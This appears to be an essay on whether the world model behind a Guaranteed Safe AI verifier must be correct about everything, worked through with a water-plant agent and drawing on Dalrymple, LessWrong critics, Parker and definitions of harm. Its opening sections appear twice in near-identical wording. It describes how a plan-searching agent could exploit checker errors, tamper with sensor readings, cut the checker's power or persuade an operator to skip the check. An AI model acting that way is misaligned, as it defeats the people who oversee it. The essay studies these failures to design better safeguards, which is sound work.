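# Must a model that covers every action an AI agent could take be correct about everything?

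## The question and the ideas it rests on

Some proposals for keeping advanced AI systems safe put a checker between an AI agent and the world. The agent proposes a plan, the checker predicts what the plan would do, and the plan goes ahead only if it passes. Suppose the agent runs a water plant. Each morning it proposes a schedule for the pumps and valves, and the checker must decide whether that schedule could make a storage tank overflow. Testing the schedule on the real tank could cause the overflow, so the checker needs a description of the plant that it can use to calculate the result. AI safety researchers disagree about how much of the world such a description has to get right.

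For a simple schedule, the description can be short. Suppose the tank holds 1,000 cubic metres and contains 800. Water comes in at 120 cubic metres an hour and goes out at 70, so the volume grows by 50 an hour. The tank is full after four hours, so a three-hour schedule passes and a five-hour schedule fails. Leaving out the price of electricity, the taste of the water and the people who drink it doesn't make the calculation less accurate.

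### World model, specification, verifier

This checker follows a design from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues. The design has three parts:

- The **world model** is a mathematical description of what would happen in the world after a given action or output of the AI system. For the tank, it is the sum of inflow and outflow.
- The **safety specification** is the full set of safety predicates, with any limits on how probable a violation may be. A safety predicate is a yes-or-no statement about the world that marks a violation when it comes true, such as "the tank has overflowed".
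- The **verifier** checks, relative to the world model, that the AI system or its output meets the safety specification.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a follow-up post by one of the paper's co-authors, gives the example of a 1% limit on the probability that a subsystem's temperature exceeds 15°C while it operates. The post contrasts the design with current practice, in which developers mostly look for examples of unsafe behaviour and patch them, but can't test every input and every future setting.

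The words "relative to the world model" limit what a proof can establish. A proof that the tank will not overflow is a proof about an equation. If silt has half blocked the real outlet pipe, the tank can overflow even though the proof is valid. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, objected in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather see that effort go into listing the threats directly. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), adds that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that a prover would also need accurate data about the starting conditions.

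Both are right that the guarantee is only as good as the model. Philosophy of science offers a standard for "closely enough". In *Model Evaluation*, the philosopher Wendy Parker (2020) argues that people should judge a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose, meaning that someone who uses it in a stated way, in stated circumstances, is very likely to achieve a stated goal. A metro map gets distances and directions wrong, so it is a bad guide to whether the next station is near enough to walk to, but it is adequate for working out where to change trains.

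By this standard the tank equation is adequate for checking ordinary schedules. The trouble starts when the agent can do more than set valves.

### Agents whose actions nobody can list

A **state** is the condition of the world, or of the modelled part of it, at one moment, such as the tank's level and the position of each valve. An **action** is something the agent does in a state, and a plan is a sequence of actions. A **policy** is a rule that assigns an action to each state, for example "open the outlet whenever the tank holds more than 900 cubic metres".

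A large number of possible plans does not by itself make checking hard. Suppose the plant has ten valves and the agent can open or shut each one every hour for a day. That gives 2^240 schedules, or roughly 10^72, far more than anyone could try. The tank equation applies to all of them, because a schedule can affect the tank only through the amount of water it lets in and out.

An **open-ended agent** is an AI system whose possible actions and plans its designers cannot list in advance. If the plant's agent had an email account and a budget, it might send an email postponing a valve inspection to save money. Some weeks later, the outlet valve might stick shut in the middle of a filling schedule. The tank would then gain 120 cubic metres an hour instead of 50, and it would be full in an hour and forty minutes. The email would have made the assumption that an open outlet lets out 70 cubic metres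 an hour false, which no valve schedule could have done. The email is a **reachable action**, meaning an action or sequence of actions that the agent could in fact carry out from where it was, whether or not anyone had thought of it.

### The argument and the reply

The argument that such a checker needs an impossibly good model goes like this:

1. The world model must answer for any action the agent could take.
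2. Those actions can touch anything in the world.
3. So the model must be right about everything.

"Right about everything" has an exact meaning. A **globally correct model** gives the true probability of every next state for every state and every action. Write P for the real probabilities, M for the model's, s for the present state, a for the action and s′ for the next state. Then the demand is

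M(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a) for every s, a and s′.

A critic raised a close relative of this argument in the LessWrong discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The critic wrote that the variables that matter for safety "can be mediated by arbitrary intermediate variables", so predicting them may contain all the difficulty of predicting the world. In the stuck valve example, whether the email leads to an overflow depends on a contractor's diary and on corrosion that nobody saw. The critic compared this to building a text predictor that has to be good only on scientific papers in lower case, which the critic thought was just as hard as predicting text in general. This claim about difficulty is weaker than the claim that every prediction must be true, because a model could be as hard to build as a globally correct one and still be wrong about many things.

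The reply starts from the same place:

1. The world model must answer for any action the agent could take.
2. The only answer the checker needs is whether a safety predicate would be violated.
3. So the model must be right about violations, for every action, and may be wrong about everything else.

With V for "some safety predicate is violated" and π for a plan, the demand shrinks to

M(V | s, π) = P(V | s, π) for every plan π that the agent could carry out from s.

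A defender of the paper replied in the same discussion that the world model only has to be good at predicting the variables that the safety specification uses, within the range of outputs that the AI system may produce. The defender pointed out that cryptographers can prove a protocol unbreakable, given some assumptions, without a predictive model of the people who use it, and that engineers can prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given magnitude without modelling the earth's climate. For an AI system, the defender suggested properties such as "the AI will never tamper with this sensor", which might not need a very detailed model either.

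The critic accepted that such checks improve safety, but wanted to see interesting cases that a purpose-built world model could handle and conventional tools could not. The critic suspected that the model itself would have to be smart in those cases. The defender suggested a detailed computational model of the human body, which might be used to prove whether a chemical is harmful to swallow. An AI system that designs drugs could then draw on many facts that the model leaves out, and the proof would still hold. The defender conceded that nobody has such a model yet.

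The bridge is a weaker precedent than it looks, because earthquakes do not search for an assumption the engineers forgot. An open-ended agent that searches over many plans may well find one that breaks such an assumption, if breaking it helps with the agent's task. The engineering examples do show that a small model can be enough for a narrow question, but in each of them something also limits what can act on the system. The defender's phrase "within the range of outputs that the AI system may produce" matters because that range is such a limit. A model that predicts only overflows can ignore the contractor's diary if the plant's agent can send only valve schedules, but it may have to account for the diary if the agent can send email.

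### Actions, outcomes and the direction of error

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the range of actions a model covers with the range of outcomes it predicts for each action. Either range can be wide while the other is narrow. A weather forecast predicts a great deal about tomorrow but covers hardly any choice of action. The conservation of energy covers every machine that anyone will ever build, but it tells us only that none of them puts out more energy than it takes in and leaves almost everything else about them open. A patent examiner can therefore use it to reject a perpetual motion machine without understanding how the gears fit together.

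The defender on LessWrong similarly argued that we can be confident about one feature of something without being confident about the whole. If we pick a building at random from anywhere on earth, the chance that it has any particular floor plan may be below one in a million, but it almost certainly has a door.

Dalrymple had relied on the same combination of wide coverage and narrow prediction in *A list of core AI safety problems*. He argues that developers who have tested a property on only some states can rule out failures elsewhere only by arguing for a universally quantified statement, one of the form "in every case, this property holds". Such a statement covers every case but concerns only one property. He thinks nobody will have enough information to prove that no unfortunate coincidence ever causes a catastrophe, so he aims for guaranteed bounds on the probability of one.

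There is a further choice, about errors. A checker can miss a violation, or it can raise a false alarm. If both kinds of error matter, the model has to give the right answer about every plan. If only missed violations matter, the model may lean towards caution, and the equality above relaxes to an inequality:

M(V | s, π) ≥ P(V | s, π) for every plan π that the agent could carry out from s.

The tank shows how much easier this can be. Suppose the gauge is poor, and the operators know only that the tank holds between 780 and 820 cubic metres. A cautious checker assumes 820, which leaves room for 180 and puts the overflow at three hours and 36 minutes. If the tank really holds 780, it will take four hours and 24 minutes to overflow, so a four-hour schedule would be safe, but the checker still rejects it. The plant loses some output, but the tank does not overflow. This also answers, at least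 for tanks, Dickson's worry about starting conditions, because the checker needed only an upper limit on the volume. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* makes the same point more generally, saying that it is often enough to predict that a variable will not exceed a certain value. Researchers in formal methods call such a cautious model a sound over-approximation, because it allows everything that can really happen and possibly more.

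A model can also be too cautious. If it likewise assumes that any email the agent sends might end with a valve stuck shut, the checker will refuse every message. The result is a **vacuous guarantee**, which comes from a model so cautious that almost no useful action passes. The LessWrong critic made this point about computer code. Some code contains a "zero-day", a security flaw that its makers do not yet know about. A world model that cannot tell such code from safe code has to block all of it, and telling them apart probably takes nearly as much intelligence as the AI system has. This objection seems to me harder to answer than the one about intermediate variables, because letting the model err on the safe side does not address it.

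## The question and the ideas it rests on

In some proposals for keeping advanced AI systems safe, an AI agent can carry out a plan only after a checker has worked out what the plan would do and approved it. Suppose the agent runs a water plant. Each morning it proposes a schedule for the pumps and valves, and the checker has to decide whether that schedule could make a storage tank overflow. Testing the schedule on the real tank could cause the overflow, so the checker needs a description of the plant from which it can calculate the result. AI safety researchers disagree about how much of the world such a description has to get right.

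For a simple schedule, the description can be very short. The tank might hold 1,000 cubic metres and contain 800 now. If water comes in at 120 cubic metres an hour and goes out at 70, the tank gains 50 an hour and is full after four hours, so a three-hour schedule passes and a five-hour schedule fails. The calculation can leave out the price of electricity and the taste of the water because neither affects when the tank fills.

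### World model, specification, verifier

This checker follows a design from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues. Its central part is a *world model*, a mathematical description of what would happen in the world after a given action or output of the AI system. For the tank, that is the sum of inflow and outflow. A *safety predicate* is a yes-or-no statement about the world that marks a violation when it comes true, such as "the tank has overflowed". The *safety specification* is the full set of these predicates, with any limits on how probable a violation may be. The *verifier* checks, relative to the world model, that the AI system or its output meets the safety specification.

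*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a follow-up post by one of the paper's co-authors, gives an example of a probability limit: at most a 1% chance that the temperature of some subsystem exceeds 15°C while it operates. The post contrasts the design with current practice, in which developers mostly look for examples of unsafe behaviour and patch what they find. Developers cannot test every input and every future setting that way.

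Because the guarantee holds only "relative to the world model", a proof that the tank will not overflow is a proof about an equation. If silt has half blocked the real outlet pipe, the tank can overflow even though the proof is valid. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, made this objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather see that effort go into analysing the threats directly. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), adds that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that a prover would also need accurate data about the starting conditions.

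Both are right that the guarantee is only as good as the model. Philosophy of science offers a standard for "closely enough". In *Model Evaluation*, the philosopher Wendy Parker (2020) argues that people should judge a model by its adequacy for a purpose, meaning whether someone who uses it in a stated way, in stated circumstances, is very likely to achieve a stated goal. A metro map gets distances and directions wrong, so it is adequate for working out where to change trains but not for judging whether the next station is near enough to walk to.

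By this standard the tank equation is adequate for checking ordinary schedules. The trouble starts when the agent can do more than set valves.

### Agents whose actions nobody can list

A *state* is the condition of the world, or of the part that the model covers, at one moment, for example the amount of water in the tank and the position of each valve. An *action* is something the agent does in a state, and a *plan* is a sequence of actions. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state, such as "open the outlet whenever the tank contains more than 900 cubic metres".

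The number of possible plans is not what makes checking hard. Suppose the plant has ten valves and the agent can open or shut each of them every hour for a day. That gives 2^240 schedules, or about 10^72, far more than anyone could try. The tank equation covers all of them because a schedule can affect the tank only through the amount of water it lets in and out.

An *open-ended agent* is an AI system whose possible actions and plans its designers cannot list in advance. If the plant's agent had an email account and a budget, it might send an email postponing a valve inspection to save money. Suppose that some weeks later the outlet valve sticks shut in the middle of a filling schedule. The tank now gains 120 cubic metres an hour instead of 50, and it is full in an hour and forty minutes. The equation is correct only if the outlet works, and the email led to the outlet failing. The email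 was a *reachable action*, meaning one that the agent could carry out from its situation at the time, whether or not anyone had thought of it.

### The argument and the reply

The argument that such a checker needs an impossibly good model goes like this:

1. The world model must give an answer for any action the agent could take.
2. Those actions can touch anything in the world.
3. So the model must be right about everything.

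"Right about everything" has an exact meaning. A *globally correct model* gives the true probability of every next state for every state and every action. Write P for the real probabilities, M for the model's, s for the present state, a for the action and s′ for the next state. Then the demand is

M(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a) for every s, a and s′.

A critic made a closely related argument in the LessWrong discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The critic wrote that the variables that matter for safety "can be mediated by arbitrary intermediate variables", so predicting them may involve all the difficulty of predicting the world. In the stuck valve example, a contractor's diary and some corrosion that nobody saw come between the email and the overflow. The critic compared this to asking for a language model that only has to be good at predicting scientific papers in lower case. That sounds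 easier than predicting text in general, but the critic thought it was just as hard. This argument is about difficulty, and it is weaker than the claim that every prediction must be true, because a model could be as hard to build as a globally correct one and still be wrong about many things.

The reply starts from the same place:

1. The world model must give an answer for any action the agent could take.
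2. The only answer the checker needs is whether the action would make a safety predicate come true.
3. So the model must be right about violations, for every action, and may be wrong about everything else.

With V for "some safety predicate comes true" and π for a plan, the demand shrinks to

M(V | s, π) = P(V | s, π) for every plan π that the agent could carry out from s.

A defender of the paper replied in the same discussion that the world model only has to be good at predicting the variables that matter for the safety specification, within the range of outputs that the AI system may produce. The defender noted that cryptographers can already prove a protocol unbreakable, given some assumptions, without a predictive model of the people who use it. Engineers can likewise prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given magnitude without modelling everything about the earth's climate.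 For an AI system, the defender suggested proving properties such as "the AI will never tamper with this sensor", which might not need a very detailed model either.

The critic accepted that such checks can improve safety, but wanted to see interesting cases that a purpose-built world model could handle and existing conventional tools cannot. The critic suspected that the model itself would have to be smart in those cases. The defender suggested a detailed computational model of the human body, which might make it possible to prove whether a chemical is harmful to swallow. The proof would still hold even if an AI system that designs drugs used a lot of information that the model leaves out. The defender conceded that nobody has such a model yet.

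The bridge is a weaker precedent than it looks, because where an earthquake strikes does not depend on which assumption the engineers forgot. An open-ended agent that searches over many plans may well find the one that breaks an assumption, if breaking it serves the agent's task. So the engineering examples show that a small model can be enough to answer a narrow question, but they also rely on assumptions about what can act on the system. The defender's proviso about the range of outputs matters for the same reason. A model that predicts only overflows can leave out the contractor's diary if the plant's agent can send nothing but valve schedules, but it may still have to include the diary if the agent can send email.

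### Actions, outcomes and the direction of error

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the range of actions a model covers with the range of outcomes it predicts for each action. Each range can be wide or narrow. A weather forecast predicts a great deal about tomorrow but covers hardly any choice of action. The conservation of energy covers every machine that anyone will ever build, but it implies almost nothing else about them than that none puts out more energy than it takes in. So a patent examiner can reject a perpetual motion machine without understanding how the gears fit together.

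The defender on LessWrong made a similar point about confidence. A building picked at random from anywhere on earth almost certainly has a door, even though the chance that it has any particular floor plan may be below one in a million.

Dalrymple relies on the same combination of wide coverage and narrow prediction in *A list of core AI safety problems*. Dalrymple argues that when developers have tested a property on only some states, they can rule out failures elsewhere only with an argument that the property holds in every case. This is a universally quantified statement, and it covers every case but concerns only one property. Dalrymple aims for a guaranteed bound on the probability of catastrophe rather than certainty, because nobody will have enough information to prove that no unfortunate coincidence ever causes one.

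There is a further choice, about errors. A checker can miss a violation, or it can raise a false alarm. If both kinds of error matter, the model has to give the right answer about every plan. If only missed violations matter, the model may lean towards caution, and the equality relaxes to an inequality:

M(V | s, π) ≥ P(V | s, π) for every plan π that the agent could carry out from s.

The tank shows how much easier this can be. Suppose the gauge is poor, and the operators know only that the tank contains between 780 and 820 cubic metres. A cautious checker assumes 820, which leaves room for 180 and puts the overflow at three hours and 36 minutes. If the tank really contains 780, it has four hours and 24 minutes, so a four-hour schedule would be safe, but the checker still refuses it. The plant loses some output, but the tank doesn't overflow. This also answers Dickson's worry about starting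 conditions, at least for tanks, because the checker needs only an upper limit on the amount of water, not the exact amount. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* makes the general point that it is often enough to predict that a variable will not exceed a certain value. Such a cautious model is called a *sound over-approximation*, which means that it allows everything that can really happen, and possibly more.

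But a model can be so cautious that almost no useful action passes, which makes its guarantee a *vacuous guarantee*. For example, if the model assumes that any email the agent sends might end with a valve stuck shut, the checker will refuse every email. The LessWrong critic made this objection using the example of computer code. Some code contains a "zero-day", a security flaw that its makers do not yet know about. A world model that cannot distinguish such code from safe code has to block all code, and distinguishing them probably takes nearly as much intelligence as the AI system has. This objection is harder to answer than the one about intermediate variables, because allowing the model to err on the side of caution does not address it.

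| | The argument | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| Range of actions | Any action the agent could take | Any action the agent could take |
| Range of outcomes | Every feature of every next state | Whether a safety predicate comes true |
| Errors that matter | Both directions | Both in the plain version; only missed violations in the cautious version |

### What would count as evidence

These choices determine how much a failed prediction counts against the model. If the model must be correct about everything, a wrong forecast of the water's taste counts against it. Under the reply's standard, that forecast is irrelevant, but a single missed overflow is serious. False alarms count against a cautious model only when there are so many that the plant can no longer do its work.

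Parker distinguishes several kinds of evidence that a model is adequate: how its makers built it, how its components perform, direct tests in the intended use, and indirect tests in other situations. In one of her examples, Haasnoot and colleagues built a model for comparing water policies in the Rhine delta through the end of the century. They could not test it directly, because at most one of their climate scenarios will happen. Instead, they ran one component on past years. They checked whether it correctly placed the water in a key set of lakes above or below the threshold where significant damage begins, so a model could be slightly off on every lake and still pass.

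That is close to the reply's standard, but with the large difference that people had chosen the policies being compared. For an open-ended agent, a good record on past plans is weak evidence, because the dangerous plan may be unlike any of them. The plant's checker could judge ten thousand schedules correctly and misjudge the first email. A claim about every reachable action has to be supported by how the model works, for instance by a proof that a spillway can drain water faster than the inlet can deliver it, whatever the valves do. The empirical work is then to check the proof's premises, such as whether the spillway is clear and whether the agent could get someone to block it.

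Some evidence arrives only once the system is running. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends a runtime monitor, which compares incoming data with the model's predictions and switches to a more conservative policy when they diverge. In 2026, the University of York said that a deployed system should also work out what a broken assumption implies for safe operation. In the tank example, a decent gauge would show within minutes that the tank was gaining 120 cubic metres an hour instead of 50, leaving more than an hour to shut the inlet. A monitor is much less useful against a violation that is complete by the time the first odd reading comes in.

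## What adequacy for purpose implies when the actions cannot be listed

Parker's examples are mostly forecasters, scientists and planners who know roughly what they will use their models for. The designers of a checker for an open-ended agent don't know this, so whether Parker's standard supports the reply, as it seems to, depends on exactly what the standard says.

### One use and a type of use

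Parker defines a model as adequate in one *instance* of use if using it that time achieves the purpose. Adequacy for a *type* of use is stricter and requires that success be very likely, which is the standard already applied to the tank equation.

A model can meet the first definition without being reliable. Suppose a climate scientist uses a model to find out whether greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since 1950, and reaches the right conclusion. The model was adequate that time, even if the same method would often fail for other features of the climate. A safety checker has to meet the second definition, because its operators must decide whether to trust it before they know how a plan turns out.

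Parker illustrates the second definition with a computer model of storm surge, the local rise in sea level near a hurricane. Its developers want it to predict whether the surge at particular places on the US coast will exceed set hazardous levels during a 48-hour forecast period. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use the model, following a particular method, in their usual circumstances, with no power cuts to their computers and a climate like today's. If the model is adequate for this type of use, the forecasters are very likely to predict correctly whether the surge will exceed those levels.

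This purpose already has the form of a safety predicate. Suppose the hazardous level at one harbour is three metres. If the model predicts five metres and the sea reaches four, it is a metre out but correctly predicts a hazard. It would miss the hazard if it predicted 2.9 metres and the sea reached 3.1, an error of only 20 centimetres. A new version of the model could have a smaller average error and still give worse warnings.

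Parker's main claim is that a model has to jointly suit the target it represents, the user, the method, the circumstances and the goal. In one of Parker's examples, a model's predictions are not accurate enough because a simplification in the model amplifies errors that are common in the users' estimates of the starting conditions. The same model might succeed with users who estimate those conditions differently. We therefore can't judge whether a model is adequate without knowing who will use it, how, when and for what.

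### Where "any action" belongs

The phrase "any action the agent could take" could describe either the circumstances of use or the goal. Suppose an AI agent operates a flood barrier in the harbour, and a checker uses the surge model to judge the agent's plans.

If the engineers put the phrase into the circumstances, the purpose is still to predict whether the water will pass three metres, but the prediction has to be right whatever the agent does. The model needs some new parts, such as how long the gates take to close and the river water that collects behind them. It still doesn't have to cover how a closed barrier affects shipping or fish. If the engineers put the phrase into the goal instead, the purpose is to predict everything the agent's actions bring about, so the model fails if it is wrong about the fish.

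If 20 yes-or-no features describe the harbour, it has 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible next states. To be right about violations, the model needs one correct number for each action, the probability that the water passes the hazardous level. To be right about everything, it needs 1,048,575 correct numbers for each action, one for every next state except the last, whose probability follows because they all add up to one. Going from ten actions to a thousand multiplies either total by a hundred, while requiring the model to be right about everything rather than only violations multiplies the total by about a million.

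So the argument for a globally correct model has a gap. Its first two steps widen the circumstances, and its conclusion widens the goal.

Widening the circumstances still adds requirements. The forecasters assume they will have power, but an open-ended agent might be able to cut off their supply. It might also alter the model's initial sensor readings or persuade an operator to skip the check. None of these actions changes the surge equations, but each makes the model less suited to the way people use it. Engineers who want correct predictions for every action the agent could take must therefore account for actions on the checker itself or prevent them.

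A wider range of actions can also expose errors that used to cancel. Parker points out that a model may predict well because all its errors are small, or because larger errors mostly offset each other. In the tank example, there is room for 200 more cubic metres, with 120 an hour coming in and 70 going out. If the model has 110 coming in and 60 going out, both figures are wrong, but the difference is still 50, so the model correctly predicts an overflow after four hours. If the agent then shuts the outlet, the model predicts an overflow after an hour and 49 minutes, but the tank really overflows after an hour and 40. A plan to keep the outlet shut for an hour and 45 minutes would therefore pass the check and flood the site.

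The purpose did not change in that example, but with the new action, an error in the inflow mattered on its own. Each action that separates two quantities in this way removes a chance for their errors to cancel. A wide enough range of actions will therefore push the model towards being right about whatever affects the tank, but not about anything else. Parker thinks the constraints on a model rarely single out one way of building it, although there are theorems that give conditions under which only one adequate model remains.

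### What "very likely" assumes

Parker does not fix how likely success has to be, because that can depend on how important the purpose is. Parker also leaves open whether the probability is a long-run frequency or a propensity, meaning a built-in tendency of the situation. This vagueness does little harm for storm surge, because a hurricane's path does not depend on where the model's errors lie. If the forecasters were right about 99 of the last 100 storms, they can expect a similar record next year unless the storms change. Parker adds that the strength of such evidence depends on the size of the sample and on whether it was random, or unusually easy or hard.

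An agent that searches for a good plan selects what it submits rather than sampling plans at random. Suppose the checker wrongly approves one plan in 10,000, and these errors are scattered at random among the plans the agent considers. If the agent submits the first plan it generates, the chance that the plan is wrongly approved is 0.01%. If it compares 1,000 plans, the chance that at least one would be wrongly approved is about 9.5%, and with 50,000 plans it is over 99%.

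Those chances become the risk of an overflow if the agent prefers the wrongly approved plans, which it can do without intending harm. If the operators reward the agent for storing water, the plans with the highest scores fill the tank almost to the brim, where a small error in the model leads to a missed overflow. Policies have exploited errors in this way in experiments with learned models.

Parker's definition can cover this case. The type of use is now "checking plans that a searching agent has selected", and the operators must be very likely to succeed in uses of that type. This standard is much harder to meet. For typical plans, the checker only has to keep wrongful approvals rare, but as the agent compares more plans, the requirement moves closer to never wrongly approving any plan the agent could carry out. The same model can therefore be adequate for checking a weak planner but inadequate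 for checking a strong one.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recognises this problem for testing. It warns that where people or other AI systems are trying to break a safety measure, an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. The paper's simple allowance for errors in the world model needs the same care. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in the real world, over n steps, with probability at least

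(1 − ε)^n.

With ε at 0.1% and n at 100, that is about 90%. The calculation is correct if 0.1% is an upper limit for whatever steps the agent chooses. If the engineers got the figure by averaging over ordinary steps, the result can be much lower than 90% for an agent that steers towards unusual steps.

Circumstances can also change when nobody is searching for errors. The paper describes an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, which suggests a failure rate below one in a million miles. That estimate might no longer hold if human drivers got used to autonomous cars and became more aggressive around them.

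This weakens both sides of the dispute. It doesn't support the case for a globally correct model, because a searching agent can cause a missed overflow only through errors that affect the predicted overflow, and errors about fish don't affect it. But the reply to that case can no longer rely on the model being accurate on average. Most engineers would be satisfied with a model that is right about overflows for 99.99% of plans, yet the first agent that plans well could still choose one of the plans the model gets wrong.

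### Narrow and broad predicates

A predicate about a water level is easy to write, but what most people want from a safe AI system is closer to "no human is harmed". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says that a world model need not be "complete", because the level of detail it needs depends on the safety specification and the context of use. By the same reasoning, a broader specification needs more detail. The paper concedes that a robust formal version of the rule "a chatbot must never give harmful advice" would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many kinds of facts about the world.

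Suppose the water plant's agent also answers customers' questions, and a parent asks whether tap water is fine for a baby's formula. "Yes" may be a good answer for most of the town but a bad one for a house with old lead pipes. A predicate about the water leaving the plant would not capture that difference. To predict harm, the checker would need information about the house's pipes, and perhaps about whether the parent is likely to follow the advice.

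With a broad predicate, the checker still gives a single yes or no, so by the earlier count it needs only one number for each action. But that number now depends on a large part of the world. The LessWrong critic's point about intermediate variables is therefore strongest for broad predicates, which bring back much of the difficulty of the wide goal.

Designers can try to avoid this by requiring that the AI system never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, which is one option in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The world model could then be simpler, but someone would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from the system, which is difficult when its workings are opaque. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) likewise defines a measure of harm relative to an agent's internal model. It takes cases in which a baseline decision had a harmless result and considers what the agent's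 model would lead it to expect from a different decision. That makes the idea precise, but an operator using the measure still has to find out something about the internal model.

Another option is a proxy, something easier to measure that usually goes along with harm, such as the number of complaints. The paper warns that a proxy can stop being a good measure of harm once an AI system optimises for it. The plant's agent could reduce complaints by making the complaints form hard to find. This is the same problem as with the searching agent, except that the error is in the specification instead of the world model.

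When people cannot tell whether a model is adequate for one purpose, Parker generally advises looking for a related purpose that is easier to achieve and still of interest. Some of the examples in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* fit that advice, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. These guarantees about particular machines are useful, but even a long list of them would not guarantee that "no human is harmed".

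### Harm and what would have happened otherwise

Designers who keep the word "harm" need to define it, and the leading definitions depend on more than how a person ends up. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) start from what they call the most widely accepted definition, which is that an action harms a person overall if and only if that person would, on balance, have been better off without it.

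Richens and colleagues first consider a disease that kills half of the people who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% survive again. But treatment 1 kills nobody, whereas half of the people treatment 2 kills would have recovered without treatment. Richens and colleagues therefore put the expected harm at 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

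The example is a problem for both sides. Suppose the state in the world model records only whether the patient is alive. A globally correct model then gives the same probabilities for both treatments, because they have the same survival rate. It is "right about everything" in the sense that the argument requires, but it cannot show which treatment harms people. A more detailed state could help if it determined in advance which patients would recover untreated and which would survive each treatment. The designers could then run the model twice from the same state, with and without treatment, and compare the results. Without such a state, they need to know how the treatments work, because outcome statistics alone do not show what would have happened to the people who died.

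A cautious checker could use an upper limit on the harm each treatment might do. Since 20% of patients die under either treatment, at most 20% of patients can be people who died but would otherwise have lived. But if the safety specification allows at most 5% of patients to die such deaths, the checker has to refuse both treatments, including the one that harms nobody.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, give a different definition, which uses a *causal model*. This is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on others, and its users can replace an equation to work out what an intervention would change. Beckers and colleagues add a utility u for each outcome, meaning how good it is for the person, and a default utility d for comparison. In the summary that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives, an event X = x that leads to outcome o causes harm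 if there are an alternative x′ and an outcome o′ such that:

- u(o) < d, so the actual outcome is worse than the default.
- X = x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′, and u(o) < u(o′).

Beckers and colleagues use the example of an autonomous car that detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. An alert would allow Bob, the driver, ten seconds to react, but the crash is only eight seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence and injures Bob. Doing nothing would have injured both drivers much more severely, so steering into the fence does not count as harm when compared with doing nothing. Bob claims that, if alerted, he could have swerved into the oncoming traffic and back without being hurt. If he is right, if the model includes that swerve as an alternative, and if the default is that Bob is unhurt, then the car harmed him. To judge the case, a checker therefore has to be right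 about what would have happened if Bob had been alerted and tried to swerve.

Correctly predicting the outcome of each alternative is sometimes not enough to identify harm. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. The refugees die whether or not the drone attacks, so a simple comparison of outcomes shows no harm, although most people would think the drone harmed them. The definition of causation that Beckers and colleagues use lets us hold some facts fixed as they actually were. If we hold fixed that the rebels killed nobody, the refugees would have lived without the bomb. We can use a model to conclude that the drone harmed them only if it represents which event killed them.

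Accurate modelling does not settle the default either. Suppose a system for reading brain scans is more accurate overall than human doctors but misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares this with what would have happened if a human doctor, who would probably have found the tumour, had read the scan. The hospital may reply that using the system was the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with other outcomes under that policy. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the default, which people would have to settle before a checker could apply the definition.

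### Correct predictions and true mechanisms

The two treatments show that "right about everything" can mean making correct predictions for every action, or giving a true account of what produces the results. Philosophers of science have long argued about whether theories must do both. In *The Scientific Image*, Bas van Fraassen holds that science aims at theories that are *empirically adequate*. *What's so special about empirical adequacy?* (Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright, 2017) reports his definition, which is that what such a theory implies about the things we can observe is true. The theory could still be false about everything we cannot observe. Parker contrasts adequacy for purpose with a more demanding ideal, in which the best possible model represents its target perfectly and completely, and cites Paul Teller's phrase for an ideal of this kind, the "Perfect Model Model".

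A globally correct model is closer to van Fraassen's standard than to Teller's phrase, because it only has to give the right probabilities for what happens next. But it also has to be right about actions that nobody takes, which van Fraassen's definition does not require. The predicate "the tank has overflowed" requires less than either. The tank equation represents the pipes with two numbers and leaves out pressure and friction, which is enough if the numbers are right for every valve setting. For most definitions of harm, however, the model also has to be right about some mechanisms.

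A model's mechanisms can also be evidence that its predictions will hold in new cases. Parker notes that some purposes include predicting something for roughly the right reasons, that is, by accounting for the main factors that determine it. Suppose one model of the tank is a curve fitted to last year's schedules and another adds up the water going in and out. The two may agree on every schedule so far, but only the second gives the operators much reason to trust its prediction for a schedule unlike any of last year's.

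Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright think philosophers ask too much even when they ask only that a theory be empirically adequate, or right about all the observable facts. A theory can be useful even if most of its predictions are wrong. They see one good reason to want empirical adequacy, which they explain by comparison with shopping. Someone who wants reliable pickles, sunscreen, sweaters and refrigerators, but refuses to think about where to buy each, should be willing to drive hundreds of miles to a shop that sells everything. Likewise, someone who wants only accurate predictions, and never wants to think about which theory to use, has reason to want empirically adequate theories.

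The designers of a checker cannot look at each plan in advance and pick a suitable model, so they want one that is reliable for any plan the agent proposes. But if the predicate is narrow, the model only has to be right about whether each plan satisfies it, and can be wrong about things that don't affect that. Such a model may still be hard to find.

### When the builder and the user are different people

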